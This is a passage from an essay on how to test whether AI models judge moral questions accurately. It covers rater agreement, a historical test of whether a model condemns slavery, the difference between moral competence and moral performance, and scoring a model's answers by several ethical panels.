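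The tester must also assume that the raters' mistakes are independent. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) shows that agreement gives either an estimate of accuracy or only an upper limit on it, depending on how people arrive at their ratings. Spencer (2006) used the same idea to estimate how often juries are right, comparing their verdicts with those of the judges in the same trials. He concluded that the estimates would probably be too high. Shared mistakes raise such estimates because they count as agreement.

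Agreement between judges is better evidence that they are right when they began by disagreeing. If a Kantian and a utilitarian hear the same new arguments about factory farming and both change their minds and come to agree, that is better evidence than the agreement of two utilitarians who held the same view all along. It isn't conclusive, because both may have been persuaded by the same bad argument.

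Testers also need to check whether the agreement is real or a product of averaging, like the shared moral ranking that Wasson and colleagues found.

### Errors of the past

Testers could use moral errors that most people now recognise, such as slavery, to check whether a judge can escape the prejudices of a particular time. A current AI model's condemnation of slavery is weak evidence of this, because the model was trained on countless texts that condemn it. A harder test would use a model trained only on texts written before most people opposed slavery. Testers could describe to it what slaves went through and see whether it found fault with slavery.

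The same model could help settle whether consistency corrects errors or spreads them. Researchers could record its verdicts on slavery, the legal status of wives and the torture of suspects, then make it more consistent and ask again. If the verdicts moved towards those we now accept, that would be direct evidence that consistency corrects errors. The training texts would need careful selection, since a model trained on abolitionist pamphlets would only have to adopt a position already in those texts.

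Testers would have to score the model by today's views, because the majority view of the time could be the error they want it to avoid. Fischman similarly argues that most judges may decide a case wrongly when the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust.

This test assumes that we are right about these questions now, which few people would dispute. It also assumes that the errors we haven't noticed resemble those we have, which is less certain. A judge who could tell from a description of suffering that slavery is wrong might still overlook a wrong whose victims suffer less visibly or haven't been born yet.

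### Right answers for the right reasons

A judge can pass many of these tests for bad reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

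Competence matters for accuracy because a judge with bad reasons may fail when the cases change. Suppose a judge condemns any act described as a lie and approves of everything else. This judge will do well on a test in which nearly every deception is called a "lie", but will approve of a salesman who "let the buyer believe" that the brakes worked.

May, one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter that AI models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. Testers therefore need new questions, including some that a model can't get right just by giving the answer the tester seems to want. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, but says future ones might.

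*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models give, as well as their verdicts. But a judge may invent a reason after reaching the verdict. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, a model given a note about the majority's choice gave the explanation that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable because it is common. To find out whether a reason matters to a judge, it is better to remove it from the case and see whether the verdict changes than to ask the judge for its reasons.

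Consistency is only part of competence, since even a model that always picks the first option can produce a transitive ranking. Even a competent judge can be inaccurate, because a judge can respond to every relevant consideration and still give some too much weight.

### Whose answers count as right

Critics object that every set of reference answers reflects the moral views of the people who wrote it. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* points out that researchers who score models against such a set assume that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, examine the dataset from which Kim and Flanigan took their moral questions. The dataset relies on moral theories, which they doubt are the right model for evaluating AI systems, and they stress that understanding a moral theory is different from behaving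 well.

Some researchers respond by proposing tests that don't need an answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose assessing whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. These tests don't impose one group's verdicts on everyone else, but a judge who is consistently wrong can pass the structural ones. The assessor also has to rely on moral views again to decide whether an answer is reasonable.

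The best answer to the critics is that every test of a moral judge requires moral assumptions, even a test of consistency alone. Counting flips requires deciding which changes to a case shouldn't matter, as the two versions of the footbridge question showed. Testers should therefore state their assumptions and check how much the results depend on them.

For example, a utilitarian panel, a Kantian panel and a Confucian panel could each grade the company's model on the 16 cases in every 100 where it stopped flipping. If the panels decide that the model settled on the right answer in 11, 12 and 13 of these cases, its accuracy has risen by three, four or five points, depending on the panel. The model has improved by every panel's standard, so the company doesn't have to decide which panel is right. All three panels could still share a mistake, as three panels from Twain's Missouri probably would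 have.

If the panels instead approve of 4, 8 and 13 cases, the model has lost four points by one panel's standard, stayed the same by another's and gained five by the third's. Whether it has improved then depends on the moral questions that divide the panels, and the company should report all three scores. Haas and colleagues would expect some results like this, because they think a model with many different users should be able to work with more than one set of moral commitments.
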